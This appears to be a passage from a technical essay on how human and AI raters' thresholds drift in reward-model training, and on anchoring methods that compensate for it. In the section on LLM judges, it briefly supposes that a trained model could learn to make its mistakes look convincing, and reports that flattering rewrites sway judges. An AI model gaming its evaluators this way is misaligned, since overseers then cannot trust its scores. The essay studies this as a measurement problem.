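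| Answer | Accuracy | Tone | Total with accuracy at 70% | Total with accuracy at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: friendly, one wrong date | 6 | 8 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| B: accurate, curt | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 6.0 |

When accuracy has 70% of the weight, B is 0.6 points ahead and wins about 65% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. When the weight drops to 50%, A is one point ahead and B wins 27%. The preference reverses when accuracy's weight falls below 62.5%.

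Tone can decide more comparisons even if raters' weights stay the same. If the wrong date in answer A had been a trivial slip, with an accuracy score of 8.5, A would have won by 8.35 to 7.2 with accuracy still weighted at 70%. A developer who sees friendly answers winning more often therefore can't tell from new pairs alone whether raters care less about accuracy or have less inaccuracy to object to. The weight on accuracy also becomes harder to estimate when answers differ less in accuracy. If those differences shrink to a fifth of their former size, an equally precise estimate takes roughly 25 times as many comparisons.

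The weights can change because developers often leave them to the rater. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) notes that raters typically choose the better output with limited instructions. In its example, a user asks why they feel tired and can't concentrate, and raters can prefer different answers depending on whether they care most about accuracy, referring people to experts, or reducing the user's anxiety. The paper analyzes two public safety datasets and concludes that raters have too much discretion and often use it arbitrarily. It does not test whether raters' priorities change with prevalence, but clear instructions about which principle takes precedence would leave less room for them to change.

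### Raters who judge one answer at a time

The cancellation argument assumes that a rater compares the two answers. A rater might instead read the first, decide it is good enough, and choose it without giving the second much thought.

Jou, Flores and colleagues (2016) found this kind of shortcut in memory tests (*The effects of weak versus strong relational judgments on response bias*). Participants saw two items, normally one old and one new, and had to pick the one they had seen before. They sometimes chose the left item simply because they recognized it, instead of comparing how familiar the two items felt and choosing the more familiar one, as they would in theory.

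Jou and colleagues also included pairs in which both items were old or both were new. People took much longer over two new items than over two old ones, and they were more confident when both items were old than when only one was. These results make sense if people were partly judging whether they recognized each item. If they had only compared familiarity, two old items should have been no easier to choose between than two new ones. The preference for one side and the difference in speed did not appear when people chose the item that was higher or lower in some attribute.

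Asking raters which answer is better resembles the attribute task, which is encouraging for pairwise comparisons, but asking which answer contains an error is closer to the memory test. Chatbot answers also take much longer to read than the items in a memory experiment, so raters may be tempted to stop early on either question.

In an extreme case, a rater reads only the answer on the left, chooses it if it seems acceptable, and otherwise chooses the one on the right. The share of times they choose the answer on the right equals the flag rate they would have had as a labeler. In the earlier example with a sensitivity of 1, that rate rose only from 50% to 53% while four fifths of the flaws disappeared. This rater's choices would therefore drift as much as their acceptability labels, but the drift would appear as a preference for one side.

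In pairs with one flawed and one sound answer, this rater chooses correctly 69% of the time with the midway threshold and 67% after the threshold shifts by half a standard deviation in either direction. A rater who compares the answers chooses correctly 76% of the time. If the developer randomizes which answer appears on the left, the shortcut adds noise but does not favor either model. If the old model's answer always appears on the left, a rater who becomes stricter will choose the new model more often, so the developer will see progress that has not happened. A change in how often raters choose the left answer would be a warning sign.

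The figure of 76% depends on the simplest version of signal detection theory. Kroll, Yonelinas and colleagues (2002), in *Separating sensitivity from response bias*, applied several models to yes-or-no and forced-choice memory tests. The traditional signal-detection model gave distorted estimates of accuracy. Separating sensitivity from bias required models with two underlying factors, and under these models people's memory was equally accurate in both tests. Predictions of how well raters will compare answers, based on how well they label them, may therefore be unreliable. The study does not show that prevalence affects either format.

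### How people and AI judges behave in each format

Several studies have compared pairwise and single-item judgments of AI outputs, but none changed the share of flawed answers during the judging. They can therefore show that a format is biased, but not that judgments made in it drift as that share changes.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an early study, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and pairwise comparisons of the same answers, then checked whether the answer with the higher rating also won the comparison. For 500 pairs that people judged, the two formats gave the same result only 41% of the time. In most mismatches, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The formats gave opposite winners in 14% of all pairs, about a third of the pairs where both gave a winner.

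Some of this conflict is ordinary disagreement between raters. A fourth person's comparisons agreed with the verdict of three others only 63% of the time, counting a tie on just one side as half an agreement. But the evaluation format also affected which training method seemed to work better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the rating-trained one.

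Language models that act as judges are more easily distracted when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering while trying to keep the content the same. Across four open judge models from the Llama and Qwen families, the rewriting reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences, but only 9% of the preferences implied by scores on a scale from 1 to 7.

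A coarse scale could look stable because small changes do not register on it. Tripathi and colleagues addressed this using answers to prompts with three formatting instructions that a program could check. When one answer broke an instruction and sounded assertive, the judges' pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if the answer had broken only one or two instructions. Their scores still identified the better answer about as reliably as before, so the scale was fine enough to detect these failures.

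When both answers followed all the instructions, the judges gave them equal scores 85% to 93% of the time but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. This bias against ties is constant, but it affects a larger share of the training data as flaws become rarer. If 10% of answers are flawed and pairs are random, 81% of pairs contain two sound answers. A judge that almost never calls a tie will still name a winner in nearly all of these pairs, often because of tone or style.

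Comparisons do better on more typical pairs. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested language models as judges on ordinary pairs of answers and on deceptive ones, in which one answer followed the instruction and the other looked good but did not follow it. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

| Judge | Deceptive pairs, compared | Deceptive pairs, scored singly | Ordinary pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored singly |
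|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% | 78.1% | 67.2% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 82.8% | 67.9% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 87.8% | 69.4% | 52.3% |

The better format therefore depends on the share of deceptive pairs. On these figures, single scores work better once deceptive pairs make up more than about 35% of the total for GPT-4o-mini, or about 90% for GPT-4o. These are rough estimates, because the ordinary pairs allowed ties and the deceptive ones did not. The models are also old, as are those in Tripathi and colleagues' study, so current judges may behave differently. Still, the calculation suggests that if the model being trained learns to make its remaining mistakes look convincing, a judge that compares answers could become less accurate even though its own behavior has not changed.

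Jeong and colleagues examined 100 of the mistaken comparisons and found that in 64 of them the judge's explanation correctly described the flaw in the worse answer, which the judge still chose. They therefore had the judge assess each answer separately before comparing them. For GPT-4o-mini, this raised accuracy on deceptive pairs from 68.0% to 78.1% but lowered it on ordinary pairs from 67.2% to 64.1%.

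The other answers shown can also affect relative judgments. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced one and checked whether the order of the other two changed. For the larger model, the order reversed in 7.1% of cases when the replaced answer came last and 13.5% when it came first. For the smaller model, the figures were 10.5% and 17.0%. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. But if a third answer can change the order of the other two, developers who collect rankings could see a preference between two answers reverse because the rest of the set has improved.

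## Whether an anchor can be added to comparison data

Letting raters reject both answers in a pair can also help, because their choices then show whether either answer is good enough as well as which is better. Economists call the option to reject both an outside option, like a shopper's option to buy nothing. Wang and colleagues discarded such rejections, but Rho and Lee propose training the reward model on them.

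### A choice to reject both answers

Rho and Lee adapt a model of choice by the economist Daniel McFadden. The rater forms a noisy impression of every option, including rejection, and picks the option with the highest impression. The average impression of rejection is C(x), the rater's threshold for prompt x. The threshold depends on the prompt because raters may demand more precision from a factual answer than from a story.

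Let R_i be the quality of answer i minus C(x). If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer upper tail, the probabilities for a set of J answers are:

P(choose answer i) = e^(R_i) / (1 + e^(R_1) + … + e^(R_J))

P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + e^(R_1) + … + e^(R_J))

The 1 belongs to the outside option, whose score is zero by definition. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, these scores have a fixed zero point, because adding a constant to every answer's score would change how often raters reject them all. A score above zero means raters would accept the answer more than half the time if it were the only one on offer.

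| Scores of A and B | Choose A | Choose B | Reject both | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 4.5 |
| −3 and −4.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 4.5 |
| 2 and 0.5, rater stricter by 1 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 4.5 |

The first two rows are the pairs that plain comparisons could not tell apart. Here the rejection rates separate them immediately.

As in Bradley-Terry training, the penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. If a rater chooses A from the first pair, the penalty is 0.31, and the choice gives no direct evidence about whether B is acceptable. If the rater rejects both answers, the penalty is 2.31, and the algorithm lowers both scores.

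In the last row, the rater's threshold has risen by 1, so both scores fall by 1. The rater now rejects the pair 23% of the time instead of 10%, but the odds of preferring one answer to the other stay the same. In this model, drift changes the anchor but not the ranking. The reward model learns only the difference between quality and C(x), so from new answers alone a developer could not tell a stricter rater from a worse model.

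### When a stricter rater also changes the ranking

This separation assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Rho and Lee consider this a tolerable approximation when all the answers respond to one prompt, but they note that correlated alternatives need a richer model. Suppose a language model produces ten nearly identical answers, each with a score of −3. Raters would reject one such answer 95% of the time and would probably reject all ten about as often. The formula counts each copy as a separate chance of acceptance, so it predicts that raters will reject all ten only 67% of the time.

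The shape of the noise also matters. Suppose a rater's impressions of two answers follow independent bell curves, as in Thurstone's Case V, and the rater rejects both when neither impression reaches a fixed threshold. If the better answer is one unit ahead and the threshold is very low, the better answer wins 76% of the time. If the threshold rises to the better answer's average, the rater rejects 42% of pairs and the better answer wins 81% of the rest, because the weaker one seldom reaches the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore makes the gap between the answers look larger without changing their order.

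The rater must also become stricter about every kind of flaw by the same amount. Otherwise the order of two answers can reverse, as in the earlier example where one answer had a factual error and the other was rude.

Because the rejection rate determines the zero, Rho and Lee warn against balancing a dataset by removing some of the rejections. Deleting half of them would raise every score by about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), which would lift some unacceptable answers above zero. The zero also becomes harder to estimate as the model improves. If raters reject only 2% of pairs, 1,000 pairs contain just 20 rejections. Rho and Lee suggest that a plain Bradley-Terry model may be enough by then.

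### A test with simulated raters

Rho and Lee tested their method on the movie-review task described earlier. The sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 for negative to 1 for positive. A program added Gumbel noise to the scores of two continuations and to the outside option's score of zero, then recorded whichever of the three scored highest as the rater's choice. The reward model learned from 10,000 of these choices.

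The noise was large compared with the scores. The simulated rater accepted one of the two continuations 42% of the time when both had the worst possible score, and rejected both 16% of the time when both had the best possible score.

To select answers, Rho and Lee divide a budget of 32 candidates into two batches of 16. If the best candidate in the first batch scores above a cutoff, the system returns it. Otherwise it generates the second batch and checks the best of all 32. If that also fails, the system can decline to answer.

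The cutoff must rise with the number of candidates, because the highest of many noisy scores is more likely to exceed zero by luck. Rho and Lee set it using hard prompts, for which fewer than about 5% of continuations seemed acceptable. They chose the cutoff so that the best of N candidates would pass no more often than a single candidate passes a cutoff of zero. For example, if 90% of single scores on hard prompts fall below zero, the cutoff for 16 candidates should lie above 99.3% of single scores, because 0.993 to the 16th power is about 0.90. The cutoffs they used were 0.599 for 16 candidates and 0.748 for 32.

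| Selection procedure | Acceptable winners approved | Unacceptable winners approved | Approved winners that were acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, cutoff at zero | 95.4% | 54.1% | 88.0% |
| Two batches of 16, raised cutoffs | 65.7% | 15.8% | 94.3% |
| Two batches of 16, cutoff at zero | 95.4% | 54.0% | 87.0% |

The raised cutoffs reduced the number of wrongly approved winners from 210 to 63, but they also rejected about a third of the acceptable ones. (The counts for each procedure add up to 2,000, although Rho and Lee describe a test set of 1,000 prompts.) Using two batches with a cutoff of zero took 6.16 seconds per prompt instead of 7.98, but did not make the system more reliable. More than half of the unacceptable winners passed whenever the cutoff was zero, so an anchor alone did not prevent bad selections.

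All three procedures used the same reward model, so the experiment shows the effect of a higher cutoff, but not whether training with an outside option works better than training on plain comparisons or on acceptability labels. It also doesn't test drift, because the simulated rater's threshold stayed fixed.

### "Both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has offered a "both are bad" button since April 2023, so real votes can be checked for drift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. The models were dated versions that vendors promised not to change and open models with fixed weights. Voters wrote their own prompts.

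For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes both early and late in the period, on average 5.3 months apart. The share rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. In Rho and Lee's model, that increase corresponds to a threshold about half a point higher, if ties count as acceptance.

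The ranking was much steadier, at least in 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes. Among that year's votes for a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. The 95% interval for its total change ran from −1.9 to 1.9 points, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The ranking was less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes, and then partly recovered.

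This is the closest we have to a direct test of the claim that drift affects labels but not comparisons, and the claim held up in 2024. The data cannot confirm the exact form of Rho and Lee's model, because if impressions follow a bell curve, a shift of this size should raise the stronger model's share by only about one point, which is within the margin of error.

A change in who votes does not explain the rise. Chen and colleagues compared each voter's earlier and later votes and found that the share rose by 1.90 points a month among voters active for at least a month. Voters who joined later were also harsher on their first vote. Harder prompts are more difficult to rule out as a cause, because the public data contain no prompt text. But the share still rose by 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts, and by 1.57 after adjusting for prompt language, difficulty and length. Voters may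 have raised their thresholds or looked more closely for flaws, and the votes are not enough to tell which.

The direction matches the widening of categories in experiments without feedback. The models on the site improved so much that one drawn from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Chen and colleagues cannot show that better models caused the stricter voting, because average quality rose almost linearly with time. They found that meeting a strong model in one vote did not make people harsher in the next, which counts against very recent contrast as the explanation.

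### Adding acceptability labels to comparisons

In 2023, Dai and colleagues proposed a different source for the zero in Safe RLHF. This method trains a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness, and a separate cost model on comparisons of harmfulness and labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe. The labels place the boundary between safe and unsafe at a cost of zero, so the zero depends on the rater's threshold for calling a response safe. The developer then trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit.

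A model can meet a limit on average cost even if some of its outputs exceed that limit. If 90% of outputs have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes successors that tighten or simplify the method. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the model meets the limit, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO avoids reinforcement learning.

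*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which introduces HC-RLHF, trains a cost model with a Bradley-Terry loss on harmfulness comparisons and counts any response with a cost above zero as harmful. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also describes costs learned from comparisons and sets the limit to zero "for simplicity". That zero is arbitrary unless safety labels or something else fixes the level, and a strict guarantee is of little use if the zero is in the wrong place.

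*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the labels in Safe RLHF have too little influence. A set of k responses has k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so the comparisons can dominate training and push a harmless response's cost score above zero just because another response was safer. In two examples, Safe RLHF's cost model gives safe responses scores of 0.80 and 0.70, which count as unsafe, while a classifier trained only on labels gives them 0.05 and 0.35.

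The imbalance between comparisons and labels is less of a problem when raters see only two responses per prompt, because each comparison then comes with two labels. Comparisons outnumber labels only when there are four or more responses. The two kinds of data are also compatible, since costs of −1 and −3 would rank two safe responses and keep both below zero. Training on labels alone avoids the imbalance but loses the ranking, which is the part that resists drift.

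Labeling each response individually does not guarantee an anchored reward. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators compared two responses and also marked whether each one leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed. But during training, an output's reward is its average margin over the other outputs in its group. Any points one output gains in a comparison, the other loses, so the rewards in every group average to zero even if every output leaks.

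Raters can also label every answer in a larger set. These labels show whether the losing answers were acceptable, which a single vote to reject or choose does not. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), participants could accept or reject each of three responses, and accepted 625 of 963. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators marked every acceptable reply in sets of four, and both rejected all four in 5% of situations. They agreed on about 88% of individual replies but on the complete set in only 62% of situations.

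### Training on good and bad answers without pairs

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), published by Ethayarajh and colleagues in 2024, trains a language model on single answers labeled good or bad. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, it draws on prospect theory, in which people weigh losses and gains differently. The rater's label determines whether an answer counts as a gain or a loss, so any drift in the rater's threshold affects training directly, with no comparison in which it could cancel out. The same applies to binary classifier optimization, a related method by Jung and colleagues.

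Developers can produce such labels from existing comparisons by labeling every winner good and every loser bad, but in the Apollo 11 example this would label the answer with the wrong astronaut as good.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* tested reward models trained on these win and loss labels, using other reward models to simulate the raters. The trained models selected better answers than Bradley-Terry models did when the labels were noisy, but worse ones when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Their score of zero means an even chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. The quality needed to score zero therefore rises as the opponents improve, so zero does not mean "acceptable".

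### A nine-point scale with three regions

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the reward model's single score with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. The chance that one answer beats another is the chance that a rating drawn from the first answer's distribution is higher than one drawn from the second's.

A fixed scale does not by itself provide an anchor, because comparisons alone do not determine where an answer belongs on it. A model that assigns all its probability to a score of 3 for the winner and 2 for the loser predicts the choice perfectly, and so does one that assigns it to 9 and 8. In practice, what the language model has already learned about the numbers' meanings provides some guidance.

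To anchor the scale, the developers add labels of bad, normal or good, which correspond to ratings of 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. Whoever assigns the labels therefore sets the zero point. For general data, an AI system assigned the labels and people made simple corrections, so the boundaries depend mostly on that system's threshold. Training can mix labeled pairs with ordinary comparisons.

The labels made the scores more reliable. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 26.7% for the original language model, 10.6% after training on comparisons, and 5.2% after training with quality labels. The model with quality labels also tended to give scores of 7 to 9 to 100 answers that experts considered good, and scores of 1 to 3 to 100 that they considered bad. But those sets contain clear cases, and a shifting threshold matters most for answers near the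 boundary.

In a separate test on role-playing prompts, about 69% of the answers were bad. The best version of the model still gave its top score to a bad answer for 41% of the prompts, though some of these prompts may have had only bad answers.

### Opponents that do not change

A developer can also set the zero by storing one just-good-enough answer for each prompt. Raters then decide whether a new answer is better or worse than the stored one. The threshold of the person who chose the stored answer sets the zero, and the thresholds of later raters cancel out.

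The opponent has to be close in quality to the answers it tests. An answer that loses to a perfect reference may still be acceptable. Lopsided comparisons also give a less precise estimate of the gap in quality. If the scores are 4 points apart, the better answer wins 98% of the time, and the standard error on the gap after 100 comparisons is 0.75, compared with 0.2 for evenly matched answers.

Raters can also see a reference answer that is not one of the responses being compared. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators saw a correct answer beside the two responses and could vote "Both bad / cannot judge". The correct answer gives them a standard that does not depend on recent outputs, at least where only one answer is right. But the "Both bad / cannot judge" option also covers items that annotators could not judge, so its vote count is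 an imprecise measure of unacceptable quality.

Responses could also be compared with refusals. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) builds preference pairs by rule for legal questions with supporting documents. If the documents do not contain the answer, a refusal beats any attempt. This part of the zero depends on what the documents contain, not on a rater's sense of quality. If the documents do contain the answer, any attempt, even an incorrect one, beats a refusal. Beating a refusal therefore shows that an attempt was appropriate, but not that the answer was good enough.

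A developer could instead ask people whether each answer is better than a refusal. That would cover quality, but it amounts to asking whether the answer is worth giving, so the responses would be acceptability labels.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Cross-prompt comparisons do not set a zero, but they link the prompts, so a developer would have to locate "good enough" only once.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* gives a further reason to collect comparisons between answers to different prompts. Such answers tend to differ more in quality than two answers by one model to the same prompt, which are often similar, so raters should make fewer mistakes when comparing them. In tests with 40,000 simulated comparisons, reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs selected better answers. The benefit was greatest when answers to the same prompt were close in quality.

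The simulated raters were reward models, which give every answer a number on one scale. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) states that the method assumes a single score function exists and that people base their comparisons on it. But it is not obvious how a person would decide whether a poem is better than an explanation of a tax rule.

When raters compare how well two answers meet the demands of their different prompts, they judge each answer against its prompt's threshold, C(x). Raising both thresholds equally doesn't change the comparison. But if a rater becomes stricter only about tax advice, a tax explanation that used to beat a poem can start losing to it, even though neither answer has changed. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't drift this way because both answers share a threshold.

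### Stored outputs as links between years

Evaluators can use old outputs to carry a standard from one period to the next. Exam boards do something similar when judges compare this year's scripts with anchor scripts from an earlier year's grade boundary.

Suppose a panel decides in January which stored answers are just good enough, and the developer fixes their score at zero. In June, raters compare new answers to the same prompts with the stored ones, and the new answers win 73% of the time. The new answers are therefore about 1 point above the panel's January threshold. Any change in the raters' strictness since January cancels because it applies equally to both answers in each comparison.

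Outputs from unchanged models can also be used to correct rejection votes for drift. Chen and colleagues studied 18 such models, each with at least 10,000 votes. Seventeen showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, and the average rise was 1.40 points a month. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted the estimate. This reduced the average trend to 0.19 points a month, although three models still showed a significant rise and one a significant fall.

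Rho and Lee's model corrects a new score by adding the rise in the threshold. If June's votes give a new answer a score of 0.3, and repeated votes on stored pairs show that the threshold has risen by 0.5 since January, the answer scores 0.8 by January's standard. Re-labeling old outputs one at a time could reveal the same shift.

Because the unchanged models on Chatbot Arena still answered new prompts, Chen and colleagues recommend a stricter anchor of fixed prompts with fixed answers. They also recommend collecting a separate acceptability judgment alongside each forced choice. They caution that some drift reflects changes in what users need, since an answer that was good enough in 2023 may be less useful to someone with better tools. They therefore suggest reporting both the current standard and the fixed one.

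Stored answers do not protect against every change in raters. If people come to care more about tone than accuracy, new answers can win more often against old ones even if raters in January would not have preferred them. Some stored answers will also go out of date, such as one that names a current officeholder. Individual comparisons are noisy too, so a developer needs many stored answers.

A successful model will also eventually produce answers that beat the stored anchors nearly every time. The developer then has to choose newer anchors and measure how far above the old ones they are. Each link between old and new anchors adds its own error. With 100 comparisons between evenly matched answers per link, the standard error grows from 0.2 points after one link to about 0.63 after ten.

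## Whether acceptability labels can be kept stable

An outside option, a safety label and a panel's choice of just-good-enough answers all depend on someone's threshold for acceptability. A developer can try to keep that threshold from moving, or let it move and measure how far it moves. Warnings and cash bonuses did little to stop the drift in Levari's experiments, so other researchers have changed what people see and the feedback they get on their mistakes.

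### Feedback and practice on known flaws

Feedback after each trial gives raters a standard other than their own impression, so they have less reason to widen a category when flaws become rare. But it can lead them to miss flaws instead, and it requires known answers, which a developer has only for outputs that experts have already judged.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues used a small set of known answers in a long search for rare weapons. People searched without feedback, except in one short block where half of the images contained a weapon and they learned after each image whether they had been right. They then missed fewer weapons in the ordinary images too. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, reports that most other remedies failed in the laboratory, but that starting with a block like this seemed to help. Some evidence suggests that it also works for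 airport screeners.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the known items have to come in a block. The researchers asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar L shapes. In ordinary trials, 10% of displays contained a T and students received no feedback. Each student did 250 ordinary trials alone and another 250 with 50 extra trials that included feedback. For about half of the students, the extra trials formed a single block, and half of those trials contained a T. For the other students, all 50 extra trials contained a T and appeared at random among the ordinary trials.

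Both arrangements helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and neither noticeably increased false alarms. In later experiments, the benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the known ones, and it came from seeing targets more often rather than from the feedback. Known examples of invented citations might therefore help raters notice other invented citations, but not arithmetic errors.

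The remedy has also failed in some studies. *When experience does not promote expertise* cites studies of identity checks in which bursts of frequent mismatches did not stop people from accepting rare fake IDs, and one in which feedback made the problem worse. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

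Some researchers have altered feedback to make people worry more about misses. Schwark and colleagues had participants search for letters and gave them mostly accurate feedback, but on 20% of displays without a target, they falsely told participants that they had missed one. Participants then missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms. Participants also won and lost points for their answers, so the feedback may not have been the only cause.

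Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, tested feedback without points. Sixty people without medical training looked for cancers in 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained one. Between blocks, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers but that they themselves were missing around 40%. This group missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but raised more false alarms. Sensitivity did not differ detectably between the two groups, so the feedback had lowered the threshold for reporting a cancer. A third group, who read that they were doing better than average, performed like the group without feedback. In a second experiment, false feedback about both misses and false alarms increased false alarms without reducing misses.

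False feedback can therefore move a threshold, but neither experiment shows that it can keep one stable. A developer would have to choose how much to exaggerate the feedback, check the effect on items with known answers, and adjust the exaggeration whenever the model changed. Raters who discovered the deception might also stop trusting accurate feedback.

### Keeping the mix of items constant

If a rater's threshold shifts when the share of flawed outputs changes, a developer can keep that share constant by adding stored flawed outputs as the model improves. Levari's dot experiment suggests that this could work, because the threshold did not drift in the group that saw a constant share of blue dots.

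Adding stored outputs with known flaws requires many extra ratings when flaws are rare. If 2% of new outputs are flawed and the developer wants 30% of the outputs raters see to be flawed, every 100 new outputs need 40 stored flawed ones, which brings the total to 42 flawed outputs out of 140.

| Flawed share of new outputs | Stored flaws per 100 new outputs, to reach 30% | Stored flaws per 100 new outputs, to reach 50% |
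|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 60 |
| 10% | 29 | 80 |
| 2% | 40 | 96 |

In the most extreme case, raters spend almost half their time on outputs that the developer already understands. To choose how many of these to include, the developer also has to know what share of the new outputs is flawed, which is usually what the labels are meant to measure. An estimate of that share from earlier labels will contain any drift in those labels.

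The flaws in the stored outputs should resemble those in the new outputs in kind and severity. Under range-frequency theory, filling the quota with severely flawed old outputs would make the current model's milder flaws look less serious, even if the share of flawed outputs stayed at 30%.

A constant mix may also keep the threshold too low for the real stream. If 2% of new outputs are flawed, and a rater has a sensitivity of 2 and the midway threshold, about 90% of the new outputs they flag are sound. The developer could have another rater check the flagged outputs, but about 10% of the outputs that rater sees would be flawed.

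### Written definitions and worked examples

Another approach is to give raters a good rubric that defines exactly what counts as a flaw. This should help, because categories widen most reliably when people have no clear standard. But developers often discover what they want only while grading. In 2024, Shreya Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners who were writing criteria for grading language model outputs. Grading the outputs led the practitioners to change their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues called "criteria drift".

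Criteria drift differs from threshold drift because people change the definition knowingly, often for good reasons. A developer can prevent it by freezing the rubric, but the rubric will then omit flaws that nobody foresaw. Alternatively, the developer can keep dated versions of the rubric and have raters judge the same stored outputs under each new version. This shows how much of a change in the flag rate comes from the new wording.

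Rubrics matter more now that developers use them to produce rewards for training. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to ask questions about scientific papers, as a peer reviewer would. Experts labeled 572 question-paper pairs yes or no on three criteria: whether the question took real thought to answer, whether specific content from the paper supported it, and whether it referred to the paper's methods or claims. A reward model learned to predict these labels, and each question's reward was the number of criteria the model predicted it would meet.

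A score of zero here means that the question is expected to fail all three criteria, whereas zero has no such meaning in a plain Bradley-Terry model. But some criteria are more open to drift than others. An expert can check whether a question mentions a particular experiment, but judging "real thought" depends on the expert's own threshold.

Experts judged that 57% of questions by human reviewers referred to the paper's actual content, compared with 26% from the trained model and 2% from Qwen2.5-32B, an untrained baseline. A team that kept labeling as its model moved through that range would see the mix of passing and failing questions change greatly. Sharma and colleagues report that their reward model predicted the experts' labels with 72% accuracy, but this does not show whether the experts would give the same labels again after such a change.

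People can disagree widely about a label even when they have a definition and examples. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied the phrase "rather than", which has become much more common in research papers since AI writing tools arrived. Four coders read sentences of the form "X rather than Y" and decided whether Y was a straw man. Their instructions defined a straw man as something no competent author in the field would seriously adopt or defend. The instructions also listed typical forms, such as an absolute claim or an obvious error, and gave examples of both straw men and real alternatives.

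The four coders marked 42, 40, 12 and 7 of the same 151 sentences as containing straw men. If the coders differed only in their thresholds, and perceived severity followed a bell curve, the highest and lowest thresholds would be about 1.1 standard deviations apart. Different thresholds are a plausible explanation for the gap between the coders who marked 42 and 7, because the first coder also marked six of the second coder's seven sentences.

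A difference in strictness does not explain the disagreement between the coders who marked 42 and 40 sentences. Their thresholds would be nearly identical, yet their reported agreement (a Cohen's κ of 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) implies that they both marked only about 16 of the same sentences. They must have meant different things by "straw man", despite reading the same definition, so correcting for strictness would not make their labels interchangeable.

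This spread is between coders, so it does not show that any one coder's threshold moved over time. Two of the coders had also judged many similar sentences earlier for another part of the study. But the result matters for long labeling projects because teams change. If the coder who marked 42 replaced the one who marked 7, the rate would rise from 5% to 28% with no change in the sentences or the instructions.

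Worked examples may help a little. When Zamaraeva and colleagues gave GPT-6 models only the definition, agreement with one of the coders was between 0.14 and 0.17. With examples that people had already coded, it was 0.27. Agreement was still low, but people did not agree with one another any better.

### Measuring drift with stored items

A developer can accept that thresholds will move and measure the movement. The usual method is to mix stored outputs into the raters' ordinary work without identifying them. The outputs stay the same, so a change in how often raters flag them suggests a change in the raters.

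Wolfe describes a version of this in a hospital. In a separate test, radiologists read 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With the radiologists' consent, researchers also spread the same images over many months of routine screening, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in routine work, more than twice the rate in the test, and raised somewhat fewer false alarms. The images were the same in both settings, so their difficulty cannot explain the difference.

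Suppose raters flagged 30% of the stored outputs in January and flag 45% in June. If the severity that raters perceive follows a bell curve, the share they flag is the part of the curve above their threshold. Let Φ⁻¹ convert a share of the curve into a distance from its center:

shift = Φ⁻¹(0.45) − Φ⁻¹(0.30) = −0.126 − (−0.524) ≈ 0.40

The threshold has fallen by 0.40 standard deviations of perceived severity among the stored outputs, so raters now call outputs flawed for milder problems.

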